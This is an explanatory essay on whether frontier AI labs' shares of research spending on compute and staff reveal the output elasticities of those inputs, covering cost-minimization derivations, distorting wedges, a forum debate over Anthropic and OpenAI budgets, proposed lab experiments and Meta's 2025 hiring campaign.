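# Why AI lab spending shares may not equal the output elasticities of compute and staff

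## How a spending share can reveal an output elasticity

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable AI models. Its research has two main inputs. Research compute is the computing power the lab uses to develop models rather than to serve customers. Research staff are the scientists and engineers who choose what to try, write the code and interpret the results. Research effort is the quantity of research that the two inputs produce together.

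Forecasters of AI progress want to know how strongly research effort responds to each input, because this determines how much research would speed up if AI systems multiplied researchers' work while the stock of chips stayed the same. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the increase in research effort from a 1% rise in compute at about 0.67%. This figure alone cuts the estimated return to software research to about a third, below the level at which progress could sustain itself.

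It is difficult to measure directly how research effort responds to more compute or staff. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that labs could give their teams randomized amounts of each and compare the results, but they concede that this would be expensive. Some forecasters instead use spending shares. If a lab spends 70% of its research budget on compute and 30% on staff, they infer that 1% more compute would raise research effort by 0.7%. This inference follows from a standard result about firms that choose their inputs to minimize costs, and it fails in specific ways when firms do not.

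### What an output elasticity measures

The output elasticity of an input is the percentage by which research effort rises when a lab uses 1% more of that input and the same amount of the other. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and 1,000 researchers. If adding 1,000 chips without hiring anyone raises research effort by 0.6%, the output elasticity of compute is 0.6. If hiring ten more researchers without adding chips raises research effort by 0.4%, the output elasticity of staff is 0.4.

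An elasticity differs from a marginal product, which is the extra research effort from one more unit of an input. In this example, each additional chip adds 0.0006% to research effort and each additional researcher adds 0.04%, about 67 times as much. Compute still has the higher elasticity, because 1% of the chips is far more units than 1% of the researchers. An input's elasticity is its marginal product multiplied by its quantity and divided by total research effort.

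If a researcher costs 67 times as much per year as a chip, the lab's 1,000 researchers cost as much as 67,000 chips. Its compute share, meaning compute's fraction of spending on the two inputs, is then 100,000 / 167,000, or about 0.6, which matches the elasticity. This match is not a coincidence if the lab has a reason to operate where the ratio of the inputs' prices equals the ratio of their marginal products.

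### The derivation

That reason is cost minimization, which means choosing the mix of inputs that produces a given research effort for the least money. C is the quantity of research compute and L is the quantity of staff. A unit of compute has price r, and a unit of staff has price w. Research effort is F(C, L), and MPC and MPL are the marginal products of compute and staff.

Suppose that the last million dollars of compute adds 3 units of research effort and the last million dollars of staff adds 5. The lab could move a million from compute to staff and gain about 2 units at no extra cost, or keep its research effort where it was and save money. Each such move makes compute scarcer and staff more plentiful, which raises the return on the former and lowers the return on the latter. The lab has reached least cost when no further move pays, that is, when a dollar buys the same extra research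 effort in either use:

MPC / r = MPL / w

Each price is then the same multiple of the corresponding marginal product. Call the multiple μ; it is what one more unit of research effort costs the lab. So r = μ × MPC and w = μ × MPL. Multiplying each equation by the quantity of the input turns prices into spending:

compute spending = rC = μ × MPC × C

staff spending = wL = μ × MPL × L

Divide compute spending by the sum of the two, and μ cancels. Then divide every term by total research effort F, which turns each product into an elasticity. With εC and εL for the output elasticities of compute and staff:

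compute share = εC / (εC + εL)

Under constant returns to scale, 1% more of every input yields 1% more research effort. For small changes, the effects of the separate inputs add up, so εC + εL must equal 1. (This is a case of Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions.) The denominator is therefore 1, so the compute share equals the output elasticity of compute, and the staff share equals the output elasticity of staff.

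Cunningham and colleagues give the derivation for any number of inputs, which matters because they split compute into computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. Each kind has its own spending share and its own elasticity. The overall compute share is the sum of the two shares, and it corresponds to the effect on output of 1% more of both kinds at once.

Assuming constant returns in research effort still allows for diminishing returns in discoveries. Research effort is an index with no natural unit, so one can define it to double when the inputs double. Diminishing returns can then enter at the step from research effort to better algorithms. A lab of twice the size may well make fewer than twice the discoveries, for example, because teams often duplicate each other's work. Cunningham and colleagues take this approach and call the assumption harmless.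 *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has the same two-step structure. Research output enters its equation for technical progress with an exponent λ, and a λ below 1 captures duplicated work. If λ were 0.8 and the compute share 0.7, then 1% more compute would raise the rate of progress by 0.56%.

Relabeling the index can restore constant returns in both inputs only if growth in the lab's size doesn't change the balance between compute and staff. No relabeling works if large labs need proportionally more compute than small ones for the same kind of work, even at the same prices.

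### Why the form of the production function does not matter

The derivation does not depend on a particular formula for F. A reader could easily think it does, because economists often illustrate the result with the Cobb-Douglas function, F = C^γ × L^(1 − γ), where the elasticity of compute is the exponent γ regardless of how much compute and staff the lab buys.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a broader family, in which a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, describes how readily one input can replace the other:

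F = [γC^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is above 1, staff and compute are good substitutes, and when it is below 1, each is of little use without the other. As σ approaches 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. Differentiating the function gives an output elasticity of compute equal to γC^ρ / [γC^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]. Solving the least-cost problem gives the same expression for compute's share of spending, so the share equals the elasticity at every value of σ above zero.

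The value of σ determines how long a spending share remains a good estimate of the output elasticity as a lab's inputs change. Consider a lab with a compute share of 0.70 that doubles its compute and keeps its staff constant. Under Cobb-Douglas, the elasticity of compute stays at 0.70. If σ is 0.5, it falls to about 0.54, because the lab now has more chips than its researchers can use well. If σ is 2.58, it rises to 0.78. The σ of 2.58 is Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A spending share therefore describes the lab at its present mix of inputs, and a forecaster who applies it to a future with many times more AI labor per chip also needs σ.

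Spending shares do not equal output elasticities when σ is exactly zero. The lab then needs compute and staff in fixed proportions, so 1% more of either input alone adds nothing, yet the lab pays for both and both spending shares are positive. The derivation breaks down because F has a kink at the lab's chosen mix, where no marginal product exists. This case matters because Whitfill and Wu also estimate a second version of their model, which uses the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run instead of its raw compute, and they find a σ of −0.10. Theory rules out a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is positive but close to zero, the equality does hold, but only for very small changes. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates contradict each other, and they say it is not obvious which specification is right.

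### A fixed budget, a large budget and a hurry

Instead of a research target, a lab may have a fixed budget, B, from investors and want as much research as that money can buy. It then maximizes F(C, L) subject to rC + wL = B. At the best mix, MPC = k × r and MPL = k × w, where k is the extra research effort from one more dollar of budget. Dividing one equation by the other gives the same least-cost condition as before, with k in place of 1/μ. The rest of the derivation is unchanged.

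The budget B does not appear in the ratio. Under constant returns and at given prices, a lab with ten times the money buys ten times as much of each input, so its spending shares stay the same. A large budget alone is therefore not evidence that compute's spending share differs from its output elasticity.

Urgency alone also doesn't change the shares. A lab racing its rivals may value each unit of research effort twice as much as a more patient lab does. It will then want more compute and more staff, but the higher value multiplies both marginal products equally and so cancels out of their ratio. A race changes the shares only if it affects one input differently from the other, for instance because the lab can get chips by next month but can't hire good researchers that quickly.

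Whitfill and Wu use this separation to divide the lab's decisions into a dynamic problem and a static one. In the dynamic problem, the lab chooses how much compute to devote to training and serving models and how much research effort to aim for. In the static problem, it buys that research effort at the lowest possible cost. Only the static problem matters for the shares, so a lab could be far too ambitious in the dynamic problem, or be losing billions, and still satisfy the least-cost condition.

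Papers on AI progress, however, often assume a fixed stock of each input rather than a fixed budget. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that a given number of researchers and a given quantity of compute (there, the compute that runs automated researchers) go to whichever research tasks raise total output most. Under that assumption, the lab makes the best use of the inputs it has, but it may not have the right amounts of them. A lab stuck with too many chips and too few people can assign both perfectly and still have a compute share far above the elasticity of compute, because the market prices in its accounts did not influence how much of each input it has.

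### What else has to be true

In the derivation, r and w are the prices at which the lab could buy slightly more or less of each input, solely for research, and the accounts contain those same prices. These are four separate assumptions, and a real lab can violate any of them.

First, the lab must be able to adjust both inputs now. Economists call an input quasi-fixed when a firm cannot change its quantity quickly, and contracted compute and trained staff may both be quasi-fixed. For example, a lab might want 2,000 researchers at current pay but have found and trained only 1,000 so far. One more researcher would add far more research than the same money spent on chips, but the lab's staff spending covers only the researchers it already has. The staff share is then below the elasticity of staff.

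Schreyer and Zinni (2018), in *Productivity measurement, R&D assets and mark-ups in OECD countries*, used data from 20 countries over 1985–2016 to test whether the stock of past research is a quasi-fixed input to national production. If it were, its cost share would be a poor guide to its elasticity, which would have to be estimated statistically. Their estimates matched the cost shares fairly well on average, though with variation between countries and over time. This gives mild support for using cost shares as a guide to long-run average elasticities. The support is much weaker for one company in one year, particularly a company whose headcount and computing power are multiplying, because errors that cancel out across 20 countries and three decades can't cancel out in a single observation.

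The second assumption is that the last unit costs the same as the average unit. The lab decides how much to buy based on the cost of the last unit, but its accounts show total spending, which gives only the average cost. Suppose that 1,000 researchers earn $1 million each, and that the lab can attract ten more only by raising everyone's pay by 1%. The wage bill rises from $1,000 million to about $1,020 million, so each recruit costs the lab about $2 million. A lab that understands this will hire only until an extra researcher adds $2 million worth of research, so an outsider who uses the $1 million average from the accounts will underestimate what staff contribute. Volume discounts have the opposite effect, because they make the last chip cost less than the average chip.

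The third condition is that neither input benefits the lab outside research. A company might buy more chips than its research justifies because it expects to serve customers with them later, or because it wants to keep them from a competitor. The compute share then includes spending for purposes other than research. Staff can also bring outside benefits, for example if a famous scientist's name helps the lab raise money.

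Finally, the accounts must record all costs, including pay in company shares, which is the obvious difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group that breaks down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, includes non-cash items such as stock-based compensation, but it cannot separate out Anthropic's staff costs. Compute's share also depends on which costs the total includes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track compute as a percentage of all research and development spending, including costs other than labor and compute. If a company spends 60 on compute, 25 on staff and 15 on everything else, that metric is 60%, while compute's share of the two main inputs is 71%. The paper proposes the metric as a sign of automation, arguing that compute's share should grow as AI systems take over human work. It also calls the metric highly feasible to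 collect, which is fair as far as bookkeeping goes, but a change in any of the four conditions would also change the metric, even if people and AI systems kept doing the same share of the research.

### The wedge

In all four failures, a unit of the input is worth more or less to the lab's research than its recorded price. The shadow value of an input is the most the lab would pay for one more unit, judged by the research it adds. The wedge, t, is the shadow value minus the recorded price, divided by the recorded price. If an additional researcher is worth $1.5 million a year to the lab's research and the recorded cost is $1 million, the staff wedge is 0.5. If an additional chip is worth only 80% of its recorded price, because the lab bought its chips partly for other purposes, the compute wedge is −0.2.

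Let V be the money value that the lab places on a unit of research effort, and let tC and tL be the wedges on compute and staff. The shadow values are then:

V × MPC = r(1 + tC)

V × MPL = w(1 + tL)

Multiply the first line by C and the second by L, and divide one by the other. V cancels, as does total research effort, and what remains on the left is the ratio of the two elasticities. Rearranging gives:

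compute spending / staff spending = (εC / εL) × (1 + tL) / (1 + tC)

With no wedges, the last factor is 1 and the earlier result holds. Otherwise, the factor's size determines the direction of the error. The compute share exceeds the true elasticity exactly when the staff wedge is larger than the compute wedge, whether because the staff wedge is large and positive or because the compute wedge is negative.

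Multiplying each item of spending by one plus its wedge and recalculating the shares recovers the elasticities from the accounts. If a lab spends 70 on compute and 30 on staff, with a staff wedge of 0.5, staff spending at its shadow value is 30 × 1.5 = 45. The implied output elasticity of compute is then 70 / (70 + 45), or about 0.61 instead of 0.70. If compute also had a wedge of 0.5, its spending would become 105 and its share would again be 105 / (105 + 45) = 0.70, because equal wedges of any size leave the shares unchanged. The table gives more combinations for the same budget.

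| Staff wedge | Compute wedge | Implied output elasticity of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0 | −0.3 | 0.62 |

When the elasticity of compute drops from 0.70 to 0.61, the elasticity of staff rises by 30%, from 0.30 to 0.39. The drop for compute may seem tolerable given how rough most inputs to AI forecasts are, but forecasts about AI systems that replace researchers depend on the elasticity of staff. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, for example, uses a compute elasticity of two thirds, so the return is cut threefold when research labor grows and chips stay constant. If the two thirds were a spending share from a lab with a staff wedge of 0.5, the correct elasticity of staff would be 0.43, and the return would be cut 2.3-fold. The proportional error in the elasticity of staff approaches the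 wedge as the staff share shrinks. At a compute share of 0.90, the same wedge raises the elasticity of staff by 43%.

Wedges also affect estimates of σ, the ease of substitution. Whitfill and Wu estimate it by comparing how the ratio of compute to staff moves with the ratio of their prices, using a regression derived from the same least-cost condition. Adding wedges to that derivation introduces an extra term, σ times the logarithm of (1 + tL) / (1 + tC). If the gap between the wedges stays constant within each firm, it doesn't bias the estimate, because the regression includes a separate constant for each firm. But if the gap widened over the same years in which compute was getting cheaper relative to staff, the estimate of σ would be too high, because part of the shift toward compute would have come from a growing shortage of people rather than from easy substitution.

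Cunningham and colleagues anticipate that labs may not minimize costs perfectly. They argue that the shares would still reflect the lab's own beliefs about marginal products and remain informative as a bound, although they do not estimate how wide the bound is. This is a reasonable answer when a lab is free to buy what it wants but misjudges what it needs. It does not help with other kinds of failure, such as a shortage of people to hire. If a lab knows that another researcher would be worth twice the salary but cannot find one, its budget reflects neither the true marginal products nor its beliefs about them.

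### Growth accounting and the study of misallocation

Economists were using payments to estimate output elasticities long before the AI industry existed. In his 1957 article *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*, Robert Solow used this method to estimate how much of the growth in American output came from more capital and how much from better technique. He assumed that capital and labor each earned their marginal product, so their shares of income equaled their output elasticities. He could then split the growth of output into three parts: capital's share times the growth of capital, labor's share times the growth of labor, and a remainder. Output per hour of work roughly doubled from 1909 to 1949, and Solow attributed about seven eighths of the increase to the remainder, now called the Solow residual. The method became known as growth accounting. Cunningham and colleagues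 do much the same for a lab when they measure the growth of research effort as an average of the growth of its inputs, weighted by spending.

Solow used shares of income, which requires that firms sell their products in competitive markets. The version for AI labs uses shares of cost, which requires no assumption about the product market. Cost shares suit labs better because research effort has no market price and a lab's revenue in a given year reflects research from earlier years.

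The wedge has its own origin in work on why some countries are less productive than others. Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, a working version of the article published under that title in 2009 in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, supposed that a factory faces a cost of capital that differs from the market rate by a factor (1 + τ). A politically connected firm with cheap credit from a state bank has a low τ, and a firm without access to credit has a high one. With α for the output elasticity of capital, their model implies:

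capital spending / labor spending = [α / (1 − α)] × 1 / (1 + τ)

This is the formula for labs with the wedge on labor set to zero. They treat a distortion that raises the marginal products of both inputs in the same proportion separately, as a distortion of output. It doesn't change the ratio of capital to labor, just as equal wedges don't change the compute share. They also point out that a high distortion on labor would look in their data like a low distortion on capital. Accounts therefore contain information only about the relative wedge.

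Unlike the forecaster, Hsieh and Klenow wanted to measure the wedges, so they had to get the elasticities from another source. They explain that, within an industry, a high average distortion on capital looks the same in the data as a low elasticity of capital. They took the elasticities from American factor shares, presuming that the United States was comparatively undistorted. American plant records left out fringe benefits and employers' social security contributions, and gave a labor share only about two thirds as large as the national accounts did, so Hsieh and Klenow scaled it up by a factor of 3/2. In the terms used here, incomplete bookkeeping alone gave recorded labor costs a wedge of 0.5, the same size as the wedge in the worked example.

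With the elasticities set this way, they calculated that moving capital and labor between plants until marginal products were as equal as in the United States would raise manufacturing productivity by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India. Equalizing marginal products completely would raise it by around 30–43% in the United States, so there were substantial measured gaps even in the benchmark, which was assumed to be undistorted. Some of those gaps may reflect measurement error. *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, a later paper by Klenow, Mark Bils and Cian Ruane, develops a way to detect certain errors in recorded revenue and inputs, but the method cannot detect errors that are proportional to the true figure. For example, an accounting system that always misses a third of staff costs makes a proportional error, which has the same effect on the spending ratio as a real shortage of staff.

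An AI lab presents the same problem, but with less information. Its accounts supply only the ratio of compute spending to staff spending, which depends on the elasticities and on two wedges. Hsieh and Klenow could take their elasticities from another country's factories, but no frontier lab is known to be free of distortions. The labs also buy similar chips and compete for the same researchers, so averaging across them would not remove any wedge they share. Correcting a spending share therefore requires either an independent estimate of the elasticities or evidence from hiring and compute contracts about how far each shadow value lies from its recorded price.

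## A ninefold gap between guessed elasticities and lab budgets

In 2025, Whitfill and Wu posted an early version of their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post was about how easily compute and staff can replace each other in AI research, and its method assumed that labs choose the mix of the two that minimizes cost. A commenter doubted this assumption and compared rough guesses of Anthropic's output elasticities and its budget, which differed by a factor of nine.

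### From doublings to a spending gap

The commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, and that doubling its GPUs (the chips that run AI models) would multiply it by 1.18, but put question marks on both numbers. Doubling an input with a constant elasticity of ε multiplies output by 2^ε, so the guesses correspond to an output elasticity of about 0.58 for staff and 0.24 for compute, a ratio of about 2.5.

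On these guesses, a cost-minimizing Anthropic would have spent about $2.50 on researchers for every dollar of research compute. The commenter guessed that it actually spent $0.28, about a ninth of that. The two elasticities add up to 0.82 instead of 1, but this doesn't affect the comparison, which uses only their ratio.

If the guesses are right, the last dollar Anthropic spent on staff added nine times as much research as the last dollar it spent on compute. In terms of wedges, a researcher might be worth nine times the recorded cost, or a chip might be worth a ninth of its recorded price. The gap could also be split, with researchers worth three times their recorded cost and chips worth a third of their recorded price.

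The difference matters a great deal for a forecast in which AI systems multiply research labor. With a staff elasticity of 0.58, ten times the labor on the same chips would raise research output 3.8-fold. The elasticities that match the guessed budget, and have the same sum, are 0.18 for staff and 0.64 for compute. Ten times the labor would then raise output only 1.5-fold. (Both calculations assume that the elasticity stays constant over the whole increase.)

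### Suspected causes and Whitfill's reply

The commenter concluded that one of the post's assumptions probably fails, for several possible reasons. Some compute comes through partnerships, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, and may not have been bought at market prices. Employees receive most of their pay in equity, which by then was worth hundreds of times more than in 2017. When labs hire, onboarding and managers' time may cost them more than wages. Labs may also buy compute because it brings in revenue, or stockpile it for a time when AI systems can do research. The commenter also suggested that the ease of substitution may have changed as the industry grew, which is a reason to distrust the post's regression but doesn't explain the gap.

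Most of these causes would push compute's share of spending above its elasticity, either by giving staff a positive wedge or compute a negative one. It is harder to tell which way partnerships would push the share, because that depends on how the accounts value the compute.

Whitfill accepted the main point, that costs might not rise in proportion to staff, because growing very quickly brings adjustment costs, or to compute, because large buyers get bulk discounts. Whitfill added that these effects might have changed over time, with adjustment costs perhaps mattering only during the rapid hiring of 2021–2024, and agreed that this would bias the post's results. Controlling for earlier staff numbers might address part of the problem, and data on Nvidia's bulk discounts would help with another part.

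The reply corrected the budget but did not dispute the guessed elasticities. Whitfill wrote that the best available data was a report by the news outlet The Information that OpenAI had spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. These figures give a staff-to-compute ratio of 0.7, which shrinks the gap to a factor of about 3.6.

Bulk discounts alone cannot explain even this smaller gap, because the last chip would have to cost only 28% of the average price. If adjustment costs alone were responsible, each additional researcher would have to cost the lab 2.6 times their recorded pay on top of the pay itself. That is conceivable for a lab that is doubling in size every year, but it is high for onboarding costs.

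### What the labs reported spending

The table compares the OpenAI figures with a broader estimate of the company's compute spending and with figures for MiniMax and Z.ai. The last column applies the ratio of 2.5 to every company, although the commenter guessed it only for Anthropic.

| Company and period | Research compute ($ million) | Staff ($ million) | Staff-to-compute ratio | Compute share | Gap at an elasticity ratio of 2.5 |
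|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024, narrow compute figure | 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 | 59% | 3.6 |
| OpenAI, 2024, broad compute figure | 5,000 | 700 | 0.14 | 88% | 18 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 142 | 48 | 0.34 | 75% | 7.4 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 183 | 72 | 0.39 | 72% | 6.4 |

These figures do not all cover the same things. OpenAI's $1 billion excludes a separate category of training compute that was three times as large. The $5 billion is an Epoch AI estimate that covers experiments, synthetic data and training runs, including those for models that OpenAI never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this estimate with the Chinese companies' spending. The $700 million covers salaries but not equity, and it includes employees who do no research. Epoch AI compiled the MiniMax and Z.ai figures from the companies'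 stock market listing documents. Their pay figures include stock-based pay but also count the whole workforce. Z.ai's compute figure covers only fees to outside providers, not its own hardware. Denain and Wu give almost the same compute spending for MiniMax, $141 million, but over a period one quarter longer, so one of the two periods may be wrong.

The broad compute figure is the better match for research compute, but it should be paired with a staff figure that includes equity. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary makes up 40% of total pay, which would raise OpenAI's staff figure from $700 million to $1,750 million. Its staff-to-compute ratio would then be 0.35 and its compute share 74%. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates a compute share of about 75% after counting only research staff, adding equity and using a broader measure of research and development.

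With these adjustments, compute makes up 72% to 75% of spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI's compute budget was about 35 times MiniMax's. The gap is then a factor of 6 to 7.5. The commenter's guess of 0.28 was therefore closer than the reply's 0.7, which came from comparing salaries without equity to a narrow category of compute.

The available figures give only an upper limit on Anthropic's own ratio of research staff spending to research compute spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.9 billion on everything other than compute in 2025, based on projections that The Information reported late that year. If all $2.9 billion had gone to research staff, the ratio would be 0.71, and the gap would still be a factor of about 3.5. A ratio of 0.28 would require about $1.15 billion for research staff, or 40% of the non-compute spending,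 which is quite possible.

### Whether the guesses are wrong

A simpler explanation for the gap might be that the labs' budgets are about right and the commenter's guesses are wrong. If the elasticities still add up to 0.82 but have OpenAI's adjusted ratio of 0.35, doubling staff would multiply research output by 1.16 and doubling compute would multiply it by 1.53. These are almost exactly the commenter's guesses with the two inputs swapped.

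Other informed guesses don't settle the matter. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecasting note from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives staff between 12% and 35% of the combined elasticity. That makes the elasticity of staff 0.14 to 0.54 times that of compute, a range that includes the staff-to-compute ratio in the adjusted budgets. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, describes the parameters as basically educated guesses, taken from other forecasting models and from asking around. The match with the budgets may not be independent evidence, since some forecasters derive their elasticities from budgets.

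Five months later, in an analysis of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, Kwa (2026) cited a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the exponents could be roughly 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. Their ratio is 1.2, which differs from the ratio in OpenAI's adjusted budget by a factor of about 3.5. But Greenblatt's 0.55 applies to making each researcher faster. Hiring more researchers would probably add less, because people working in parallel duplicate work and have to coordinate. The highest of these guesses about the ratio is 18 times the lowest, so the commenter's guess is weak evidence on its own that labs' budgets are distorted.

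If the commenter's elasticities are correct and constant, and a lab with a ratio of 0.35 can buy as much of either input as it likes at recorded prices, then it could multiply its staff by 2.7, cut its compute by 61%, and get about 44% more research from the same budget. Labs in close competition are unlikely to overlook an opportunity of this size for years, so simple misjudgment is a poor explanation of the gap. Either the guesses overstate what staff contribute or something prevents labs from making the trade.

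AI coding tools offer a rough test, because they raise the output of a lab's staff without giving it more chips. If each researcher's output is multiplied by U and the overall pace of research by P, the elasticity of staff is approximately ln P / ln U. Kwa infers from an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge per day that each researcher produces roughly 2.5 to 2.8 times as much as before. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. Together, these two statements are compatible with any elasticity below about 0.7, including the commenter's 0.58. Anthropic's employees reported a median fourfold gain in March 2026. Taken literally, this would put the elasticity below 0.5 and rule out the commenter's guess, but people often overestimate how much AI helps them. Kwa's estimate is also uncertain, since AI systems may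 write more lines of code to do the same job.

In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (March 2025), five researchers at AI labs considered a scenario with about 900 times more cognitive labor. The interviews led to an overall estimate that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, which implies an average elasticity of labor between 0.10 and 0.44. At the commenter's rate of 1.5 per doubling, 900 times the labor would make progress more than 50 times faster. This counts somewhat against the commenter's guess, but less than it seems to. If compute for experiments is a bottleneck, as the report predicts, the first doubling of labor would add much more than the ninth.

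Some evidence points the other way. *Resource Democratization*, an earlier survey of more than 500 AI researchers, found more concern about limits on talent and data than about access to compute, with few differences between universities and companies. We would expect concern about talent if good researchers were worth much more than their pay. But this concern does not measure elasticity, because a lab can badly need ten more specialists even if a 1% larger staff would add little to its total output.

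### Measuring the elasticities directly

An experiment inside a lab could replace these guesses. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers random compute budgets and measuring how much they innovate, and Cunningham and colleagues would randomize staff as well. A lab might randomly assign its teams to continue as before, get twice the compute or get twice the people. After some months, it would compare the groups' output, measured for example by how much they had reduced the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. The elasticity of the doubled input would be the logarithm of the ratio of that group's output to the first group's, divided by the logarithm of 2. Random assignment matters because labs normally give more chips and people to their most promising projects, so comparing large and small teams would mix the effect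 of resources with the quality of the ideas.

Such an experiment would need many teams. Suppose the output of otherwise similar teams has a standard deviation of 0.5 in logarithms, so that a team one standard deviation above the typical one produces about 1.6 times as much. To distinguish a 1.5-fold increase in output from a 1.18-fold increase with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a lab would need nearly 70 teams with doubled compute and as many with doubled staff. With five people per team before the doubling, that is close to 700 researchers, plus several hundred recruits. Even then, the results would describe teams rather than the whole lab, because they would not fully capture how one team's discoveries help the others. A short trial would also understate the value of recruits who are still learning the job.

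Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version of the experiment that uses AI labor in place of human labor. A lab can assign AI agents to a team within a day and take them away again, without hiring or training anyone. The experiment would measure the elasticity of AI labor, which is arguably what forecasters most want to know. It would reveal the elasticity of human staff only if the agents and the researchers did much the same work. The agents also run on chips, so the lab would have to supply their computing power separately from the team's budget for experiments.

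Their cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. The third answer can be used to check the first two. If the effect of each input doesn't depend on the other, a manager who answers 1.5 and 1.18 to the first two questions should answer about 1.77, their product, to the third. A much higher answer would mean extra researchers are worth far more when they come with extra chips.

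The question should specify colleagues as skilled and experienced as the present staff. If managers imagine untrained recruits, their answers will include the cost of onboarding, which belongs in the wedge and not in the elasticity. A doubling is also a much bigger change than the 1% used to define an elasticity. If the elasticity of staff is 0.30 and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5, doubling the staff raises output by 18%, and converting that answer gives an elasticity of 0.23. With a σ of 2, the result is 0.34. These errors are small compared with a sixfold or sevenfold gap.

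A survey of the people who set the budget could also distinguish mistaken beliefs from obstacles. If managers answer 1.16 for staff and 1.53 for compute, their budget matches their beliefs, and only an experiment could show whether those beliefs are correct. If they answer 1.5 for staff and 1.18 for compute but still spend three times as much on compute, they already think the marginal researcher is the better purchase. Either something other than the recorded prices must be keeping them from hiring more researchers, or they must want the chips for another purpose.

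No frontier lab is known to have published results from either kind of study in 2025 or 2026. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed both among the data they hoped labs would provide. The closest recent survey is by METR (2026), which asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers, how much more value they create with AI. They reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but these were from AI tools, not from more colleagues or chips. Such self-reports can be wrong. In an earlier METR experiment, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Managers might be no better at judging the effect of doubling their staff overnight with the same compute if they have never seen it happen.

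## Meta's 2025 hiring campaign and the effect of racing

In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million for their first year of work. If labs hire until the last dollar spent on staff buys as much research as the last dollar spent on compute, offers this large are evidence that these researchers contribute a great deal. But Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A company in a race may also pay extra to keep a researcher from working for a competitor, and that extra pay buys no research.

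### Pay packages, retention payments and departures

Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) trace the campaign to the failure of Meta's Llama 4 models, after which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg rebuilt the company's AI organization. In June 2025, Meta bought a stake in Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new effort. Meta confirmed the investment and Wang's move, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and the stake carried no votes. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, according to two people familiar with the deal cited in Reuters' *Meta finalizes $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI* (2025), which is consistent with the $29 billion valuation Scale announced. In its annual results, Meta (2026) recorded $18.3 billion of purchases of equity in unlisted companies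 in 2025, up from $11 million in 2024, but did not list Scale separately.

The pay packages are less certain. The first public figure came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who claimed that Meta was offering OpenAI's researchers signing bonuses of $100 million (Nolan, 2025, *Meta’s $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*). Bort and Temkin (2025), in *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*, cite a recruit who disputed this and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, who implied at a staff meeting that only a few people in very senior roles might have had such offers. WIRED then reported packages of up to $300 million over four years. According to The Decoder (2025), at least ten of these offers went to OpenAI employees, mainly for leadership roles, and they included shares that the recruits would own immediately. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*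 reports that a Meta spokesperson called such reports false, and cites Bloomberg's figure of $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large AI models.

Meta's accounts allow only a rough check. Share-based pay across the company was $5.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, $1.6 billion more than a year earlier. Meta's core research team, called TBD Lab, had about 50 members, according to Fortune (2025). If each had earned $75 million a year, the annual average of the largest package that WIRED reported, the team would have cost about $0.9 billion per quarter. The increase is large enough to include that amount, but it could have many other causes, since Meta has nearly 79,000 employees.

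OpenAI paid to keep its people. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, wrote to colleagues that it felt as if someone had "broken into our home and stolen something", according to Outlook Business. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent*, reported that Altman announced special awards for about a third of the workforce in August 2025. The awards were to be paid over two years and were worth millions of dollars each for key researchers. Wilkins, in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor*, cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that put OpenAI's stock-based pay in 2025 at an average of $1.5 million for each of 4,000 employees, or $6 billion in total. Whitfill and Wu's salary assumption implied that all of OpenAI's pay in 2024 came to only $1.75 billion.

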